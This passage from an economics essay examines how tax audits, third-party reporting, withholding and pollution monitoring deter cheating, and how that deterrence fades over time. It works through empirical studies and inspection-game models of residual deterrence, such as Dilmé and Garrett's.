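Suppose a man can save 100 by leaving some interest off his tax return and will pay a fine of 500 if the tax office notices, so his deterrence threshold is 20%. His initial belief is Beta(1, 19), which puts the risk at 5%, so he cheats. If the tax office catches only 5% of such omissions, he will probably get away with it for years. But if a computer catches nearly all of them, he pays a fine every year. After the fourth fine his estimate is 5/24, or 21%, and he stops. A real taxpayer would probably learn faster, because a letter quoting the bank's figure also shows him how the tax office knew.

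Once he reports honestly, he sees nothing that would lower his estimate again, like the Czech drivers who had slowed down. People learn from experience under matching that they were too confident, whereas after a sweep they learn that they were too afraid.

The best evidence comes from the Danish experiment with audits and threatening letters mentioned earlier. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, used a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. In the half the tax authority audited, people had evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that a third party had reported, but on roughly 40% of the income that no third party had reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so overall evasion was about 2%.

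Some of the contrast may reflect differences between people, since the self-employed have more self-reported income than employees. But if Danes paid their taxes mainly out of honesty, they would not have hidden so much of the income that nobody else reported. The low rate applies only to income that left a record, because auditors would rarely find cash wages that neither the employer nor the worker had written down.

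Denmark also makes honest reporting easier than cheating. The tax authority fills in much of the return from third-party reports before the taxpayer sees it, so anyone who wants to understate their wages has to change a figure the authority already has.

### The paper trail in value-added tax

VAT gives businesses a reason to keep records of one another's sales. Suppose a miller in Chile, where the rate is 19%, sells a baker flour for 1,000. The miller owes 190 in VAT on the sale, and the baker can deduct 190 from her own VAT bill if she has a receipt. If he leaves the sale off his return, her records will contradict it. They could agree to leave the sale out of both their books, but then she would lose the 190 he saved. She might still agree if she is hiding sales of bread and doesn't want large flour purchases to reveal them. She can hide those sales because her customers have no tax to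 deduct and so don't need receipts.

In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) tested whether this paper trail reduces evasion. Most Chilean firms kept continuous records in handwritten books, but the tax authority could see them only during an audit, so it could not check them continuously.

In late 2008 and 2009, the authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, telling them it had selected them for analysis and might summon them for an audit if it found irregularities. After the first batch, the median VAT payment rose by about 12% compared with firms that got no letter, then gradually returned to the level of those firms over about 15 months. Letters about the duty to pay tax or the authority's website produced no similar increase.

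The monthly payments show how a threat's effect fades, which the trials in Minnesota and Denmark could not. The authority had not increased its audits to match the letters, so firms could discover over time that little had changed. A second batch of letters five months later worked at least as well as the first, but it went to different firms, so it doesn't show whether a firm would believe the threat twice.

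The response depended on who the customer was. Among firms that sold both to consumers and to other businesses, the letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the share that declared more consumer sales than a year earlier. The increase for sales to other businesses was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Pomeranz concludes that firms had already been reporting most of their sales to businesses. Firms may instead have thought the letter was only about consumer sales, but her interviews with almost 100 business representatives gave little sign of this.

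A second experiment suggests that the paper trail has little effect without the threat of an audit. The authority planned to audit 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms whose returns looked suspicious, and warned a random half of them in advance. The warned firms' suppliers became 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, but the warned firms' customers showed no detectable change. The warned firms may have begun to insist on receipts, or their suppliers may have realised that an auditor would compare the two sets of books. Both explanations are more likely than word of mouth, which should have affected customers too. Because of delays and an earthquake, the authority audited only 27% of the firms, and Pomeranz could identify trading partners only for those. However, the audited firms in the warned and unwarned groups were similar in most respects.

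### Withholding tax from card sales

In Costa Rica, when a customer pays a shop by card, the card company reports the sale to the tax authority, withholds up to 6% of it and sends this money to the authority the next day as an advance on the shop's sales tax. The shop can deduct the advance on its monthly return. In theory, withholding should make no difference to evasion, because it gives the authority no information beyond the report and doesn't change how much tax the shop owes.

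In August 2011 the government changed the formula for each firm's withholding rate. It announced the change only a few weeks ahead and based the new rates on old tax returns, so firms could not influence their new rates. Brockmeyer and Hernandez (2022), in *Taxation, Information and Withholding*, compared firms whose rate rose with firms whose rate stayed the same. Doubling the withholding rate made the affected firms pay 32% more sales tax, and the reform increased total sales tax revenue by 8%. The tax rate, the rules on reporting card sales and the frequency of audits had not changed.

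Part of the increase was money that firms never claimed back. They left 27% of the withheld tax unclaimed before the reform and 38% afterwards, perhaps because keeping track of it was too much trouble. The rest came from a 21% rise in the tax that firms declared. Brockmeyer and Hernandez attribute about half of the effect to each, but their other figures suggest that unclaimed tax accounts for closer to a third. Withheld tax rose from 15% to 30% of what these firms paid. For every 100 they paid before the reform, they paid 132 afterwards. The unclaimed part rose from about 4 to about 15, which is 11 of the extra 32.

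The amount of withheld tax that firms don't claim back doesn't depend on perceived risk, so it won't fall as fear of inspection fades. It could still shrink as firms learn to claim. Brockmeyer and Hernandez's model predicts that firms are more likely to claim when more is at stake, yet the unclaimed share rose when the amounts doubled. This may be because many of the firms that didn't claim were new to withholding.

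The rise in declared tax came entirely from firms claiming less for their purchases. Firms seem to have concluded that the authority was watching them more closely in general. If they had reacted only to learning from their card statements that the authority knew about their card sales, they should have declared more sales. The increase in declared tax was larger among firms that had never had tax withheld before and among those that had previously under-declared.

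### Cheating on the lines that nobody matches

Firms in Ecuador claimed more costs when the tax authority told them about gaps between their declared revenue and third-party records. In 2017 Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal reported that these firms amended their old returns to show more revenue, matching the authority's figure if it had given one. But for every extra dollar of revenue, they also claimed 96 cents of extra costs. Their taxable profit rose by only four cents, which brings in one cent of tax at a rate of 25%.

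Some of these costs may have been real, since a firm that hides a sale may also hide the purchases it made to supply it. But cheating would produce the same pattern. In Brockmeyer and Hernandez's model, a firm that knows what third parties have reported gains most by declaring exactly those sales and overstating its costs, which are harder to check.

Results in the two countries may differ because the firms learned different things. The notices in Ecuador showed firms which discrepancy the authority had found and, by implication, what it had missed. The Costa Rican card statements, which showed withheld tax, were a vaguer warning. The taxes were also different, since Ecuador's notices concerned income tax, which allows deductions for many kinds of cost, whereas the Costa Rican firms were claiming back sales tax already paid on their purchases.

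Matching can therefore keep one line of a tax return accurate for years while the authority collects very little extra tax. The notices in Ecuador would have looked successful to anyone who checked only declared revenue.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

Cheating can also move to days when nobody is checking. Between 2001 and 2013, about 42% of American air-particle monitors ran only one day in six. According to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures, monitoring on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA published the coming year's dates on its website, so polluters, unlike Chilean fish vendors, didn't have to work out the schedule from experience.

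Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to track pollution on the other five days of each six-day monitoring cycle. Monitoring days fall on a different day of the week each cycle, so differences between weekdays and weekends cancel out. Apart from the monitoring schedule, pollution has no obvious reason to follow a six-day cycle.

| Situation | How much cleaner the air was on scheduled days |
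|---|---|
| All sites with one-day-in-six monitoring | 1.6% |
| County recently close to the legal limit | More than 7% |
| Same county after a spell of good air | Almost no difference |
| Sites with daily monitoring | No detectable difference |
| After a one-day-in-six monitor closed | No detectable difference |

The closures also helped Zou show that the gap came from temporary cuts in pollution on monitored days, not from polluters shifting their emissions to the other five.

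County and city governments had reason to help, because a county that exceeds the EPA's limits faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for roads. Local governments sometimes issue public warnings that ask people to pollute less, and in the 346 cities and metropolitan areas that Zou studied, they were 10% more likely to do so on monitored days. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can probably adjust their output more easily.

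The average gap is small, and if particles at ground level followed the satellite readings, the monitors would understate average pollution by only about 1.3%. With a gap of 7%, the error would be nearly 6%, and gaps that large occurred when counties were so close to the limit that a few per cent could affect whether they passed.

Because polluters know the inspection dates in advance, pollution can return the morning after an inspection ends. This pattern can continue for years because inspections always follow the schedule.

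The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found similar gaps, concluding that pollution increases when certain monitors are offline. At sites that monitored one day in three, fine particle levels were about 9% higher on unmonitored days, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that nearly 36% of intermittent sites had worse air when offline. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large a difference counted as worse, because about half of all sites would have slightly dirtier air on unmonitored days by chance.

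The inspector general warned that the published schedule lets companies adjust their emissions (Reilly, 2025, *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*). But Paul Bergstrand said in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026) that the analysis "did not indicate any malicious behavior". The EPA agreed with the report's recommendations.

### Who controls the monitor

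The auditors also found that fine-particle levels were about 4% higher when daily monitors were down, according to Oil & Gas Watch. The published calendar can't explain this, since daily monitors have no scheduled days off. Wildfire smoke or a heatwave might pollute the air and also cause equipment to fail. Local officials might also switch monitors off when they expect bad air.

In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether local governments shut down pollution monitors when they expect high pollution. They compared shutdowns with pollution alerts, which local governments issue based on their own forecasts. They started with a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that officials were suspected of deliberately shutting down during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. That monitor took 33% fewer samples on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across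 the country, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

China automated its air-quality stations because it suspected local officials of tampering with the readings. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported levels of coarse particles just before and just after the change, which came on different dates in different cities. Reported pollution immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the air had not changed, the old figures were about 26% too low. New instruments that read higher than the old ones would also produce a lasting jump, so the size of the increase alone does not measure tampering. People searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the change, which suggests that some residents had believed the earlier figures.

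The improvement in reporting lasted because officials had less opportunity to alter the data, regardless of how likely they thought they were to be caught. But they may have found another way to influence the readings. Private firms operate the automated stations, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a drop in air pollution around the time a city signs other contracts with the firm assigned to its stations. The firms could be making their customers' readings look better, as some power plants seem to have done with their own chimney meters. A real improvement in the air could also explain the drop, so an independent measurement, such as a satellite's, is needed to tell the two apart.

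Monitoring can also stop working even when the records remain accurate. In 2008 Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster described an attempt to reduce absence among government nurses in the Indian state of Rajasthan. A charity recorded whether the nurses came to work, and the local health administration agreed to punish the worst absentees. Attendance improved greatly at first. Then the administration let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which an absence didn't count, and within 18 months the scheme had no effect.

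The example of the man hiding interest shows why excuses weaken deterrence so much. Suppose a nurse also gains 100 by staying away and pays 500 if the administration punishes her. Even if the charity records every absence, once officials excuse four out of five, her expected penalty is only 100 and she breaks even. The effect can therefore fade even though every absence is still detected and everyone knows it. The same would happen if a tax office matched every return and then ignored the discrepancies.

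### Checks that people cannot see

A check that nobody knows about can catch cheats but not deter them. Many firms in Costa Rica seem not to have known how much the tax authority could see. Third parties must report transactions to the authority, but they usually don't have to tell the firm concerned. Brockmeyer and Hernandez found that a significant share of firms declared less than third parties had reported, even though the authority routinely compared the figures. A firm that knew about the comparison would have had little reason to declare less and risk an audit. However, firms also declared more tax when third parties began to report on them, so some must have known or found out.

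Tickets from the speed cameras outside Prague made drivers slow down, even though the cameras were already recording every car. Drivers evidently learned something from the tickets that they had not learned from the cameras alone.

Slovenia came close to testing visibility on a national scale. Since 2016, businesses there have had to verify each cash sale electronically with the tax authority as it happens. They also had to give every customer a receipt until January 2022, when the government began requiring one only if the customer asked. Businesses still had to verify every sale during this period, and the full receipt requirement returned in April 2023.

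Bobek, Zver and Horvat (2026), in *Legislative Shifts and Tax Compliance*, compared the monthly number of verified receipts in six sectors from 2019 to 2023. Their table of test results shows no significant difference between the 15 months without the duty and the other 45 in shops, hospitality or personal services, yet they write that receipts in all three fell significantly during 2022 and recovered in 2023. The only significant difference is in IT and business services, where they describe receipts as stable or growing.

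These results also do not show that receipts are unimportant. The rule changed across the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group, and the other months include the pandemic lockdowns. In the worst month, restaurants and bars verified about 0.8 million receipts, compared with an average of 11 million. A moderate fall in 2022 would be hard to detect among swings that large. Bobek and colleagues also report that sectors relying more on cash had larger falls, with a correlation of −0.82, but from only six sectors.

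Even a clear fall would not have shown the effect of visibility alone, because the reform probably also changed the true risk of detection. The electronic system records a sale only if the seller enters it. When every customer should get a receipt, a customer or an inspector can notice a missing one and suspect that the waiter may be pocketing the money, but a missing receipt is no longer suspicious once receipts are optional.

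Some governments reward customers for getting receipts, either by using the receipts as lottery tickets or by letting people deduct part of the VAT they have paid from their income tax. In 2019, the economist Joana Naritomi studied an electronic receipt programme in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. The programme raised tax revenue by 3.5%, according to Brockmeyer and Hernandez.

A tax authority can make its background checks visible more cheaply by telling people that it holds records about them. The contrast between Costa Rica and Ecuador suggests that it should say less about which records it holds, because people who know exactly what it can see also know where they can cheat. But this evidence only compares two countries with different taxes, and nobody seems to have tested a vague notice against a precise one on the same firms.

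## A repeated game in which deterrence fades

In the earlier examples, the shopkeeper reacts to inspectors who never react to her. Real agencies do react to firms, because inspecting an honest firm costs money and finds nothing. This makes fading deterrence harder to explain. If a conviction frightens everyone into honesty, the agency should stop inspecting, and firms that foresee this have no reason to be frightened. In a model where both sides think ahead, the agency therefore needs a reason to keep inspecting while hardly anyone cheats.

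### The one-shot inspection game

In the inspection game, a firm decides whether to cheat and a regulator decides at the same moment whether to inspect. Suppose, as before, that the firm gains 100 by cheating but pays a fine of 500 if caught, for a net loss of 400. An inspection lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.05 and a conviction raises it by 10, measured in the regulator's own units. Each cell of the table lists the regulator's payoff first.

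| | Firm is honest | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator waits | 0, 0 | 0, 100 |
| Regulator inspects | −0.05, 0 | 9.95, −400 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the firm always cheated, the regulator would always inspect, and the firm would do better to be honest. If the firm were always honest, the regulator would never inspect, and the firm would do better to cheat. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side choosing at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. The regulator inspects 20% of the time, which is the firm's deterrence threshold. The firm cheats 0.5% of the time, because the expected reward from an inspection (0.5% of 10) then equals the cost of inspecting.

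The offence rate therefore depends on the regulator's costs and rewards, not on the fine. If the fine doubled to 1,000, the regulator would inspect half as often and the firm would still cheat 0.5% of the time.

Suppose the regulator plays this game every week against a new firm, and everyone hears about convictions. In equilibrium, a conviction has no effect on the next firm. If only 0.1% of firms cheated in the week after a conviction, an inspection would bring in 0.01 on average and cost 0.05, so the regulator would not inspect. Firms would realise this and cheat. An inspection costs the same whatever happened last week, so the offence rate has to be 0.5% every week. Deterrence can last and then fade only if something carries over from one week to the next.

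### A cost of starting

In *Residual Deterrence*, Dilmé and Garrett (2017) connect the periods by making it expensive to start inspecting. A regulator that did not inspect in the previous period must pay a start-up cost *S*, for example to hire specialists or learn how an industry works. They mention the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which had to pay for a forensics laboratory and new experts when it began pursuing large companies over privacy in the late 2000s.

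The regulator meets a new firm each period. Firms differ in how much they would gain by cheating, and each knows only its own gain. The public hears about convictions but not about inspections that find nothing. The regulator's discount factor is *d*, so a reward of 1 in the next period is worth *d* to it today. Inspecting for ever would cost it *i* in today's terms, so inspecting for one period costs (1 − *d*)*i*. A conviction is worth *y*. With *d* = 0.95, *i* = 1 and *y* = 10, the figures are the same as in the table above.

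The solution depends on how much it is worth to the regulator to be already set up for inspections.

- In ordinary times it is worth exactly *S*. If it were worth more, the regulator would certainly start inspecting, no firm would cheat, and the inspections would be a waste. If it were worth less, the regulator would never start, and every firm would cheat.
- Just after a conviction it is worth nothing. Everyone now knows that the regulator was inspecting, and if it were sure to carry on, no firm would cheat. It must therefore sometimes stop, and it is willing to stop only if carrying on has no value.

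The first of these fixes the offence rate in ordinary times, *a*. The cost of starting must equal what the regulator gets for it:

*S* = −(1 − *d*)*i* + *ay* + (1 − *a*)*dS*

The regulator pays for one inspection and wins a conviction with probability *a*. Otherwise it enters the next period already set up, which is worth *S* then and *dS* now. Rearranging gives

*a* = (1 − *d*)(*i* + *S*)/(*y* − *dS*).

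With the numbers above, the offence rate is 0.5% if starting is free, 1.9% if *S* is 2 and 4.0% if *S* is 4. The more it costs the regulator to start, the more offending there has to be before it does.

### From a conviction back to normal

After a conviction, the regulator stops inspecting with some probability, but firms cannot see whether it has. They think an inspection is more likely than in ordinary times, so fewer of them cheat. Each period without a conviction then makes them a little more confident that the regulator has stopped, because a regulator that was still inspecting would have convicted a firm that cheated, whereas one that has stopped convicts none. By Bayes' rule, each such period multiplies the odds that the regulator is still inspecting by one minus the offence rate.

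Firms therefore learn slowly when deterrence is strong. Suppose they start with even odds that an inspector is present. If 10% of firms cheat, one period without convictions reduces the odds to 0.9, which is a probability of 47%. If only 0.1% cheat, it reduces them to 0.999, because an inspector who was present would almost certainly have found nothing either. The shopkeeper could learn from every day without a visit, but these firms learn only from the absence of convictions.

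As the odds fall, more firms cheat, and quiet periods become more informative. Eventually offending returns to *a*. From then on, a regulator that had stopped starts again with just enough probability to keep the firms' estimate from falling further. Offending stays at *a* until the next conviction, which restarts the cycle.

For example, suppose firms' gains are spread evenly from 50 to 150, every firm caught loses 400, and *S* is 2. Offending stays below 0.05% for 19 quiet periods, rises to 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.7% in the next four, and then settles at 1.9%. Deterrence therefore lasts a long time and then collapses quickly, whereas after most sweeps it declines gradually. Offending would rise more slowly if fewer firms had gains near the top of the range.

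In this example, the perceived risk falls only from 27.3% to 27.0%. Firms' thresholds range from 11% to 27.3%, so this small fall is enough to make the most tempted firms cheat, while nearly all firms stay honest. A survey that asked firms to rate the risk from 1 to 7, as the Norwegian tax trial did, would not detect the change.

### Longer deterrence with more offending

A higher start-up cost makes residual deterrence last longer. Once offending is back to normal, being set up to inspect is worth *S*. For it to be worth nothing just after a conviction, the cost of the fruitless inspections that come first must cancel out that future value, so a larger *S* requires more of them. If nobody offended during this spell, it would last *n* periods, where *dⁿ* = *i*/(*i* + *S*). That is about 21 periods when *S* is 2 and 31 when *S* is 4. The few convictions that do occur make it slightly longer.

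The table gives the results for the same range of gains. The last column averages over the whole cycle.

| Start-up cost *S* | Offence rate in ordinary times | Periods of residual deterrence | Average further wait for a conviction | Long-run offence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 735 periods | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 3 | 660 periods | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 23 | 200 periods | 1.7% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 33 | 93 periods | 3.0% |

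A regulator with a start-up cost of 4 gets the longest spell of honesty from each conviction, but it has six times as much offending overall as one with no start-up cost, because the offending rate between spells is higher. Dilmé and Garrett prove that a higher start-up cost raises long-run offending when *d* is close enough to 1, meaning that inspections are very frequent. They could not rule out the opposite for lower values of *d*. An evaluator who judged agencies by how long their convictions deterred others could therefore favour the one with the highest start-up cost. Dilmé and Garrett suggest reducing start-up costs, for example by keeping a research team that can turn quickly to new kinds of offence.

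Long spells of deterrence require very large start-up costs, at least with these numbers. A start-up cost of 2 equals the cost of 40 periods of inspection. Organising a raid on a few hundred bars probably costs as much as one or two periods of inspection, which would give a spell of about three periods. The model seems better suited to price-fixing or pollution cases, where an agency has to build up expertise, than to sweeps of shops.

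### What if firms can see the inspections?

The cycle depends on firms not knowing whether the regulator has stopped inspecting. Dilmé and Garrett also solve a version in which the regulator must disclose after each period whether it inspected. Firms then don't have to guess, and the offending rate depends only on whether the regulator inspected in the previous period. The rate is (1 − *d*)*i*/*y* after an inspection and ((1 − *d*)*i* + *S*)/*y* after a period without one. When *S* is 2, these rates are 0.5% and 20.5%.

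Deterrence then ends one period after the inspections do, just as the shopkeeper stops being honest once she knows the sweep is over. The long-run offence rate in the example is about 15%, compared with 1.7% when inspections are secret. A regulator that can inspect in secret keeps going until it catches someone, and spreads the start-up cost over many periods. If everyone learns that it has started, offending drops at once, so the regulator has to recover the whole start-up cost from a single period's chance of a conviction, and it won't start unless that chance is high.

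Dilmé and Garrett prove that disclosure increases offending when inspections are frequent enough, though it can reduce offending when *S* and *d* are both small. The result is an argument against letting firms know when inspectors have left, as the Chinese government did by publishing how long its teams would stay. It doesn't count against publicising penalties, because convictions are public in both versions.

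The argument so far assumes that the regulator wants convictions. Dilmé and Garrett defend this assumption by pointing to a trade publication that ranks competition authorities partly by their successful prosecutions, and to the police in Ferguson, Missouri, who concentrated on raising revenue from tickets. But the head of the Italian revenue agency told parliament that his raids were mainly meant to deter. A regulator that cares only about reducing offences can also produce the cycle, because firms stay honest for a while after a conviction. With such a regulator, a second equilibrium is also possible, which Dilmé and Garrett call a "crime wave". Firms ignore convictions, so the regulator gains nothing by inspecting and never does, and every firm cheats. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, and the model does not explain how an agency could move from the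 crime wave to the cycle.

### Three rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is recency, which fits some of the laboratory results. In this account, the true inspection rate stays the same, and a conviction frightens people only until they stop thinking about it.

Dilmé and Garrett's main example of recency outside the laboratory is the economist Daniel Chen's study of British soldiers in the First World War. The army passed more than 3,000 death sentences for desertion and other offences, but carried out only about 12% of them. In a draft of *The Deterrent Effect of the Death Penalty?*, Chen (2012) argues that the choice of whom to execute was close to random, so he could compare desertion within a division after an execution and after a commutation. Officers read out the details of executions on parade and pinned them to notice boards, but kept commutations quiet. Dilmé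 and Garrett cite a 2016 version as finding that executions modestly reduced desertion among English soldiers, although there was no sign that the true risk had gone up.

The evidence for even a modest reduction is weak. The 2012 draft reports only limited evidence that executing deserters deterred absences. The final version, *The deterrent effect of the death penalty?* (Chen, 2025), concludes that executions did not strongly deter desertion overall, and that desertion rose in the executed soldier's unit when he was Irish. Chen attributes the rise to resentment of an authority that many Irish soldiers thought illegitimate.

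Even if executions had deterred desertion, that would not have proved a recency effect either. Soldiers heard about executions but not commutations, and even a regular division of about 18,000 men had only two or three executions a year. A soldier who was unsure how often the army shot deserters could reasonably raise his estimate after hearing of an execution.

In the second rival explanation, people learn about an inspection rate that never changes. Block and colleagues used it to explain why bakers cut their prices after price-fixing cases. Dilmé and Garrett object that models of this kind do not explain why deterrence fades. Their objection seems too strong, because the shopkeeper's estimate of the inspection rate gradually falls again as days pass without an inspection.

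A better objection is that people who keep learning about a fixed rate become harder to surprise, so the tenth sweep should have much less effect than the first. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, every conviction has the same effect because it proves that the regulator was inspecting a moment ago. The weaker effect of repeat inspections in China and of later bribery cases in the United States fits learning about a fixed rate better. But in the Lyon experiment, passengers reacted more to the second crackdown than to the first.

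The third possibility is that monitoring breaks down by chance. *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance* (Halac and Prat, 2016) studies a manager who can judge a worker only while she understands what he does. Her understanding can lapse at any moment, restoring it is expensive, and the worker can't tell whether it has lapsed. In the version closest to an inspection, she can catch him doing badly. When she does, he is certain that she is paying attention, and he works hard. His confidence then declines because her understanding may have lapsed since, and because she hasn't caught him again, which suggests that it has. If her understanding lapses once a year on average and she does nothing to restore it, the chance of a lapse alone reduces his confidence to 61% after six months.

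The worker's effort stops declining once it is low enough. The less he works, the more likely an attentive manager is to catch him, so restoring her attention eventually becomes worthwhile. From then on she restores it at a constant average rate, and his effort stays constant until she next catches him. If the manager can recognise only good work, his effort keeps falling, because the less he works, the less reason she has to pay attention.

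In Halac and Prat's model, effort changes over time much as honesty does in Dilmé and Garrett's, but for a different reason. Dilmé and Garrett's regulator stops inspecting on purpose, and how long deterrence lasts depends on its costs. In Halac and Prat's model, the duration also depends on how often monitoring breaks down, and deterrence could last almost indefinitely if breakdowns were rare enough. Someone who saw only the offences could hardly tell the two causes apart, but the agency's staff records might show whether it had reassigned its inspectors or lost them.

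### Do convictions cluster?

Dilmé and Garrett propose a way to distinguish their explanation from recency using only the dates of convictions. If the true inspection rate is constant and a conviction merely frightens firms, fewer of them cheat afterwards, so convictions must become rarer. In their model, inspections become more likely after a conviction, so convictions could become rarer or more common, depending on whether the fall in offending outweighs the rise in inspections. If convictions tend to come in clusters, recency alone cannot be the explanation.

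Only a rise in convictions would distinguish the two accounts, because a fall fits both. Dilmé and Garrett's model usually predicts a fall, at least when start-up costs are large. Just after a conviction, the regulator has to be willing to stop inspecting, so the expected benefit of an inspection can't exceed its cost. With the numbers above, this means at most 0.5% of firms cheat then, compared with 1.9% in ordinary times when *S* is 2. For convictions to increase immediately, inspections would have to become at least 3.7 times as likely, or eight times as likely when *S* is 4. In the example with gains from 50 to 150, inspections become only about 1% more likely, and convictions almost cease. Clustering is plausible mainly when start-up costs are small, but then there is little residual deterrence to explain.

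Clusters can also have other causes. One member of a cartel may confess and expose the rest, or a recession may push many firms in an industry into fraud at once. A sweep such as the Milan raid also produces a cluster because it makes many inspections at once.

Dilmé and Garrett think a police crackdown in the Georgetown district of Washington, one of Sherman's cases, counts against a purely psychological explanation. Arrests and fines rose sharply for six months while crime fell modestly, so residents who thought the risk of punishment had risen were right. But residents still believed this at least a month after the crackdown ended. Dilmé and Garrett attribute the mistake to imperfect information, since nobody had told residents that the police had stopped. Recency would explain it equally well, and the extra arrests during the crackdown don't help to decide between the two explanations.

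Inspection records would provide a better test. If they showed that inspections were no more frequent in the months after a conviction than at other times, Dilmé and Garrett's explanation would fail, however the convictions were spaced. A researcher could also compare kinds of enforcement with different start-up costs. If Dilmé and Garrett are right, residual deterrence should last longer where starting is more expensive, while the recency explanation gives no reason to expect a difference.

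### When silence suggests a weak inspector

A firm that has not been audited for a long time may conclude that the inspector cannot carry out an audit. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models an inspector who may be permanently short of capacity. Unlike the firms in Dilmé and Garrett's model, the firm learns at the same speed however few firms cheat, because it sees every audit, including those that find nothing.

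This simplified example ignores strategic behaviour by the inspector and the firm. Suppose a weak inspector audits in 5% of periods and a strong one in 30%, and the firm initially believes there is a 20% chance that its inspector is weak. It therefore expects an audit with a probability of 25%. A period without an audit has a probability of 95% under a weak inspector and 70% under a strong one, so each such period multiplies the odds that the inspector is weak by 95/70, or about 1.36.

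| Missed audits in a row | Chance that the inspector is weak | Expected audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 25% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 32% | 22.1% |
| 3 | 38% | 20.4% |
| 4 | 46% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 54% | 16.6% |

A firm with the shopkeeper's threshold of 20% would start cheating after the fourth missed audit. A single audit would stop it again, even if the audit found nothing. An audit multiplies the odds of weakness by 5/30, which cancels out almost six missed audits. After five missed audits, it would raise the expected audit rate back to 26%.

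In the full model, a strong inspector also chooses how hard to try, and the firm may be one that would never cheat. A detected violation ends the relationship, so a firm that cheats also risks its future profits. Lukyanov proves that a long enough unbroken run of missed audits makes every firm that is willing to cheat do so, while a strong inspector tries as hard as it can. The theorem requires that:

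- even a strong inspector who makes little effort audits more often than a weak one, so that a missed audit always suggests weakness;
- a weak inspector audits too rarely to deter a firm that thinks only about the current period, while a strong one at full effort audits often enough;
- an audit is worth its cost to the inspector when the firm is certain to be cheating;
- the inspector's belief that the firm would never cheat is below a certain limit.

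Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap because once the firm has come to think the inspector is incapable, trying harder doesn't help the inspector. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, firms suspect, often correctly, that the regulator has chosen to stop inspecting.

If firms are patient, the theorem guarantees the trap only after a very long run of periods without an audit. In Lukyanov's numerical example, a weak inspector audits in 2% of periods and a strong one in 20% or 80%, depending on effort. A run of 61 periods without an audit is enough when the discount factor is 0.5, but the proof requires 1,396 when it is 0.95. These are upper limits, so firms may start cheating much earlier. The theorem does not show that such a run is likely. A few clean audits can also end the trap.

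Lukyanov also finds that, for the same average audit rate, strengthening the weak inspector helps deterrence. Suppose the agency in the illustration raised the weak inspector's rate from 5% to 15% and offset this by cutting the strong one's from 30% to 27.5%. The firm would still expect an audit in 25% of periods at first. After five periods without an audit, it would expect one in 23% of periods, compared with 16.6% under the original rates, so a firm with a threshold of 20% would stay honest. The two arrangements might not cost the same, since strengthening a weak office may be more expensive than maintaining a strong one.

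## When concentrated checks work better than evenly spread ones

An authority with a fixed number of checks can spread them evenly or concentrate them on certain days, places or people, and it can announce the plan or keep it secret. Suppose it can check the shopkeeper on 10% of days, and her deterrence threshold is 20%. If it spreads the checks evenly and she knows the rate, she cheats every day. If it announces that it will check only in alternate weeks, the risk in those weeks rises to 20%. Assuming she stays honest when cheating would only break even, she now cheats half the time. If her threshold were 10%, spreading the checks evenly would work better, because it would keep her honest every day.

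Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used the example of deterring speeding drivers to ask whether teachers should tell pupils what an exam will cover. He concluded that teachers should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard, because a small chance of a question on any topic might not get these pupils to study at all.

Concentration helps in this example only because the shopkeeper knows which weeks are risky. If the authority kept them secret, she would put the risk at 10% every day and cheat until she noticed a pattern. The authority also has to carry out the checks it announces. Nobody cheats in the announced weeks, so the regulator in Dilmé and Garrett's model would be tempted to stop checking. Allocation models usually assume that the authority can commit to its checks, for example by fixing a rota in advance.

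### People with different thresholds

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that a sweep can reduce crime even if its targets are no more likely to offend than anyone else. In the paper's example, half of 100 citizens never offend, and the other half offend unless they are certain to be caught. Half of each group has brown eyes and half has blue. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain to be caught, so 50 people offend. If they check everyone with brown eyes instead, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes offend.

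When traders' thresholds vary more widely, whether concentrated checks work better depends on how the share of people who cheat falls as the risk rises. The table below uses invented figures for a street where most traders have thresholds between 10% and 25% and everyone cheats if there is no risk. The authority can still check only 10% of days on average.

| Risk on days with checks | Traders who cheat at that risk | Share of days the checks can cover | Cheating over all days |
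|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 15% | 70% | 67% | 80% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 25% | 20% | 40% | 68% |
| 30% | 10% | 33% | 70% |
| 40% | 4% | 25% | 76% |

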